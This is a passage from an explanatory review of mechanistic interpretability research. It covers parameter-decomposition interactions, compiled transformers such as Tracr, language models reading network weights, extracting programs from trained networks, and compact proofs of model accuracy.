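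Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are incomplete for this reason, and they have begun to study the missing functions. This should be easy for the pieces that produce queries, keys and values, and for those that lead into the MLP neurons, because their inputs are weighted sums of earlier pieces' outputs, apart from a normalisation step. It is harder for the pieces that lead out of the neurons, because each takes input from many neurons, and each neuron may depend on every piece that leads in. Suppose one piece adds 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another adds −3. The first alone would give an activation of 2, but together they give 0, so the effect of each depends on the other.

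There is a reason to expect fewer of these interactions than the architecture allows. If one MLP layer both recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in and adds up months of the year, any interaction between the two circuits would cause errors, so training should discourage it. To check this roughly, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated an interaction strength for every pair of pieces $c$ and $c'$ that lead into the same layer of neurons:

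$$I_{c,c'} = \frac{\sum_i |u_{ic}|\,|u_{ic'}|}{\sum_i u_{ic}^2}\cdot\frac{\sum_t |g_{tc}\,a_{tc}|\,|g_{tc'}\,a_{tc'}|}{\sum_t (g_{tc}\,a_{tc})^2}.$$

Here $u_{ic}$ is the weight with which piece $c$ writes to neuron $i$, $a_{tc}$ is what the piece reads at token $t$, and $g_{tc}$ is its importance there. The first fraction is large if the two pieces write to the same neurons, and the second is large if they are active on the same tokens. A piece's interaction with itself is 1.

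Suppose $c$ writes to two neurons with weights 2 and 1, and $c'$ writes only to the first, with weight 1. If $c$ is active on ten tokens and $c'$ on five, with one token in common and always at strength 1, then $I_{c,c'} = 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ and $I_{c',c} = 2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$. So we can mostly ignore $c'$ when describing $c$, but we may have to mention $c$ when describing $c'$.

In the model's first layer, most of these values were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between pieces that the grouping method had already put in the same component, or involved a few pieces that interact with nearly everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may mean the decomposition went wrong there. They call the measure crude because it doesn't account for whether an interaction affects the output. The result makes a full description look more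 feasible, but it doesn't provide any of the missing functions.

### Networks with a known program

A description of a trained network is hard to check because nobody has the right answer to compare it with. One way around this is to build a network from a known program. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do, such as selecting earlier positions and averaging over them. Lindner and colleagues then built Tracr, a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. Researchers can run an interpretability method on the compiled network and see whether it recovers the program. *Tracr* (2023) recommends treating such tests as a minimum requirement, because nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

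Writing enough programs was a bottleneck at first. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs with their compiled weights in *TracrBench*. They asked GPT-4-turbo to write 101 test programs, but it got only 57 right, even with 20 examples in the prompt and five attempts at each, so they wrote the rest by hand.

A method can pass these tests and still fail on ordinary networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on compiled transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) aims to narrow this gap with 85 transformers trained by gradient descent. The training makes their heads and MLP layers respond to interchange interventions as the parts of a compiled network do. Another model in the set follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for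 identifying indirect objects. The weights in these networks look more natural than compiled weights, but the training still makes each step happen in a part chosen in advance.

### Why compiled weights are easier to read

By late 2026, language models could do the compiling themselves. Researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network in a single reply. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) then tested how readable such weights are. They used a network that Astra had written to play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They gave the weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each to translate the network into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network.

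Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, a match that few descriptions of a trained network come close to. The two models' explanations of how the network works also matched. The network ignores the bricks. In its first layer, two units detect the ball's direction and another four work out where it will come down, allowing for bounces off the walls. The second layer then moves the paddle to that spot.

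This may be because only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero, the first layer uses just six of its 32 units, and the units in the second layer act like switches that are fully on or fully off. They act this way because the weights are large, with a typical nonzero size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. Astra also decided what each unit should compute before setting any weights, while nothing in gradient descent makes each unit do a single job.

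When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games and gave Astra the weights, Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the games work. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes but described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually has to stand still to hit it. A simple heatmap of the first layer's weights shows the holes just as well. The comparison with Breakout is not entirely fair, since Astra had no code here and had not seen the game's rules.

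Image networks gave a similar result. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of networks with about 125,000 parameters, again without tools. One network classified small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it named them according to the dataset's usual order, so every name was wrong. It seemed to do accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers and fill in the middle from memory. Most of these tests were run only once.

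Special training helps with part of the problem. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), a language model fine-tuned to read weights predicted the outputs of small transformers it had not seen with 99.0% accuracy, but only when the training broke the calculation into explicit steps. The difficulty was in combining the steps, not in accessing the weights. Even when a model can carry out the steps, it has not explained what they are for.

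Compiled networks also come from a biased sample of tasks, since someone must already know a program for each one. Nobody has a short program for recognising handwritten digits. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that does this, its attempts were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape and 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit. What the trained network learned may look nothing like a program that a person or a language model would write.

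### Extracting a program from trained weights

The hardest test of the hypothesis that training produces algorithms is to turn trained weights into a program that runs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) had an early success in *Opening the AI black box*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward, on 62 algorithmic tasks. Their method converts the hidden states into whole numbers, works out how each input changes them, and searches for a formula that describes the changes. For example, a network that tracks whether a string contains an odd number of ones needs only two states and a rule for switching between them.

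The method produced correct Python code for 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, solved 30 when asked to write the programs itself. The method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not. It uses no human-written code, and it can find a program only if the network has learned something close to one.

Transformers are harder because information can take many paths through them. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) first rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a version of RASP. Each path through the residual stream gets its own variable, expressed in terms of tokens and positions instead of the stream's arbitrary coordinates. The translation is exact if the model's normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones, but the program for a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent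 character in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

The method then removes everything that makes little difference to the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining matrices with simple rules, such as "select the previous position". For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, this left a three-line program. It calculates each character's share of the string and outputs the character with the largest share. For "abaac", the shares are 0.6 for "a" and 0.2 each for "b" and "c", so it outputs "a". A one-layer model trained on the same task yielded an equivalent program.

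Another program checks whether brackets are properly nested to a depth of at most four. It averages over everything read so far, as the sparse Python model did when it miscounted brackets in long lists, but it avoids that error by comparing the average with the share of the start marker, which occurs exactly once. After the start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. Subtracting the closing brackets' share from the opening brackets' share and dividing by the marker's share gives a depth of 1. At a given depth, a longer string shrinks the difference and the marker's share by the same factor, so the division still gives the right depth. The description "the network averages over brackets" would fit both models, but anyone relying on it alone would predict the wrong behaviour for one of them.

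Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program made the same predictions as the model, at every position that counted in training, on at least 90% of inputs. They trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested on up to 150. Success depended heavily on whether the model itself still worked on the longer inputs:

| Type of task | Programs found when the model handled longer inputs | Programs found when it did not |
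|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as copying and sorting | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

We would expect this pattern if some networks learn a general procedure and others learn something messier. But a failed extraction is weak evidence that no program exists. The method worked for brackets nested to a depth of 2, 4 and 12 but failed for depth 3, because the normalisation in that model could not be made linear. It is unlikely that only the depth-3 model lacked an algorithm.

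The successes also call for some caution. Huang and colleagues use learned masks, without an adversary, to decide what to remove. The six-piece explanation of "The princess lost" passed the same kind of test even though it left out much of the computation. There is more reason to trust their programs, because they come from an exact translation and work across many lengths. Still, a program that matches the model's outputs could omit parts that the intact model uses.

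Another option is to change the architecture to make extraction easier. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a specially designed Discrete Transformer, which avoids some of these problems but no longer explains ordinary transformers. Nobody has extracted a comparable program from a full language model, and Huang and colleagues think such a program is unlikely to be short. They find it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are an example, since they use the same two steps as the program Huang and colleagues extracted for copying a string without repeated tokens.

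### Turning a description into a proof

A program that agrees with a network on every tested input might still disagree on an untested one, but a proof can rule this out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used descriptions of small transformers to prove that their accuracy could not fall below a certain level. The transformers had one attention head and no MLP layer, and their task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

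The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.44. With four inputs, the margin is smallest in cases like 40, 39, 39, 39, where the 40 receives 3.44/(3.44 + 3) = 53% of the attention. This margin is thin but sufficient if the head copies accurately.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once. For example, if the head gives little attention to small numbers, the proof can cover all sufficiently small numbers by checking one case, the most harmful effect that any of them could have. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks, whose true accuracy averaged 99.92%. The table gives the average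 guarantee for some of these strategies.

| What the proof relies on | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it runs every input) | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The separate paths through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also a shared worst case for small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also attention that depends on one direction, the number's size | 4 million | 67.5% |
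| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% |

Understanding the network therefore shortens the proof by a factor of millions, but the guarantee gets weaker. Some of the loss comes from taking the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose one part does the most harm when the last number is 10, and another when it is 50. A proof that adds these worst cases together allows for a situation that can never occur, since the last number can't be both. We can avoid much of this loss if we know which parts barely depend on the last number. Without one trick of this kind, the 70.2% guarantee drops to 34.9%.

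The rest of the loss reflects errors in the description. The attention scores are only very nearly a rank-one function of the numbers' sizes, so the proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the approximation leaves out. In networks where the scores were closer to rank one, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees, so the guarantee is a useful way to grade a description. It is stricter than the adversarial test in parameter decomposition because a proof has to cover every combination of removals, including the worst one, which an adversary can miss.

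It also has the same weakness in a more severe form. If we approximate each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately and assume that their small errors combine in the worst possible way, our bound on the total error is orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee becomes useless. In the real network, the errors mostly don't combine this way, but there may be no short explanation of why. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a serious obstacle in deeper networks and suggest settling for arguments about typical errors instead of the worst case.

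Wu and colleagues have since extended the method from finding a maximum to networks that compose rearrangements, where it exposed the gaps in two earlier explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for grading mechanistic explanations from any source because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. For now, it works only where someone can state precisely what the network should output, which is easy for the largest of four numbers but not for the next word of a sentence.

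### Comparing networks without describing them

A good description takes a lot of work, so it would help to know when one description covers several networks. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to check this without writing the description down in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They count two descriptions as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

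To compare two networks, they first make variants of each by altering parts that don't seem to matter for the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm as the original. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's, and ask whether a network is closer to its own variant or to the other network. If both networks use the same algorithm, each should win about half the time. With $n$ rounds of two comparisons each, and $s$ the number of times a network is at least as close to its own variant, the score is

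$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

In 100 rounds, 100 wins out of 200 would give a score of 1, while 190 wins would give 0.1.

Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-written RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count duplicates. They made 100 networks for each program, with different architectures and weights. Pairs of networks that followed the same program got high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

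On the indirect-object task, pairs of models from the same family, GPT-2 or Pythia, had an average score of 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, but pairs from different families averaged only 0.13. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one algorithm in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of all sizes. If the result holds up, researchers could study a model with 160 million parameters and apply the description to one with 2.8 billion. But models in a family also share training data and much of their architecture, and this alone might make their activations similar. Two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high against GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

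The method also depends on knowing which parts of a network don't matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on published circuits to identify these parts, but those circuits may leave out parts that the intact model needs. A high score is useful only once someone has described at least one of the networks.

### Short descriptions of what?

Nearly all of these methods favor short descriptions, but of different things. Transcoders and sparse autoencoders describe the activations with a short list of the features active on an input. Parameter decomposition is meant to give a short description of the weights in use. In the four-layer model, for example, identifying one of the 9,972 pieces takes about 13 bits, so listing the 205 needed at a typical token takes about 2,700 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the contents of the pieces. Researchers ultimately want a short description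 of the computation, which neither kind of list provides.

The three can differ. Those 205 pieces form 20,910 pairs. Most pairs never meet at the same nonlinearity, but describing how the others interact could take far more space than the list. It could also take much less, if one simple rule covers most of them. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat the number of pieces, their rank and their frequency of use as stand-ins for simplicity, and say they have no principled measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

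A single line of an extracted program can contain a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens, so counting lines doesn't solve the problem. With the four-layer model's vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, such a matrix would have about 2.5 billion entries, far more than the model's 67 million parameters. Any count also depends on which operations are built into the language.

Proof length is a better measure because it includes the work of checking every matrix, and the proof's guarantee shows how much the description left out. Gross and colleagues also count a proof's "unexplained dimensions", the numbers someone would still have to look up in the network after accepting the description. A proof that runs the network on every input leaves about a billion of these, and the shorter proofs leave between 4,000 and 16,000. But both measures depend on how clever the proof's writer was, and nobody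 has calculated either for a language model.

A description can also be shorter if we accept more error. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly yes-or-no importance scores with graded ones, so that one decomposition could give descriptions ranging from a rough one that uses a few pieces to a full one that uses them all. That would make the trade-off between error and length explicit for the weights in use, but we would still need a way to measure the length of the computation.
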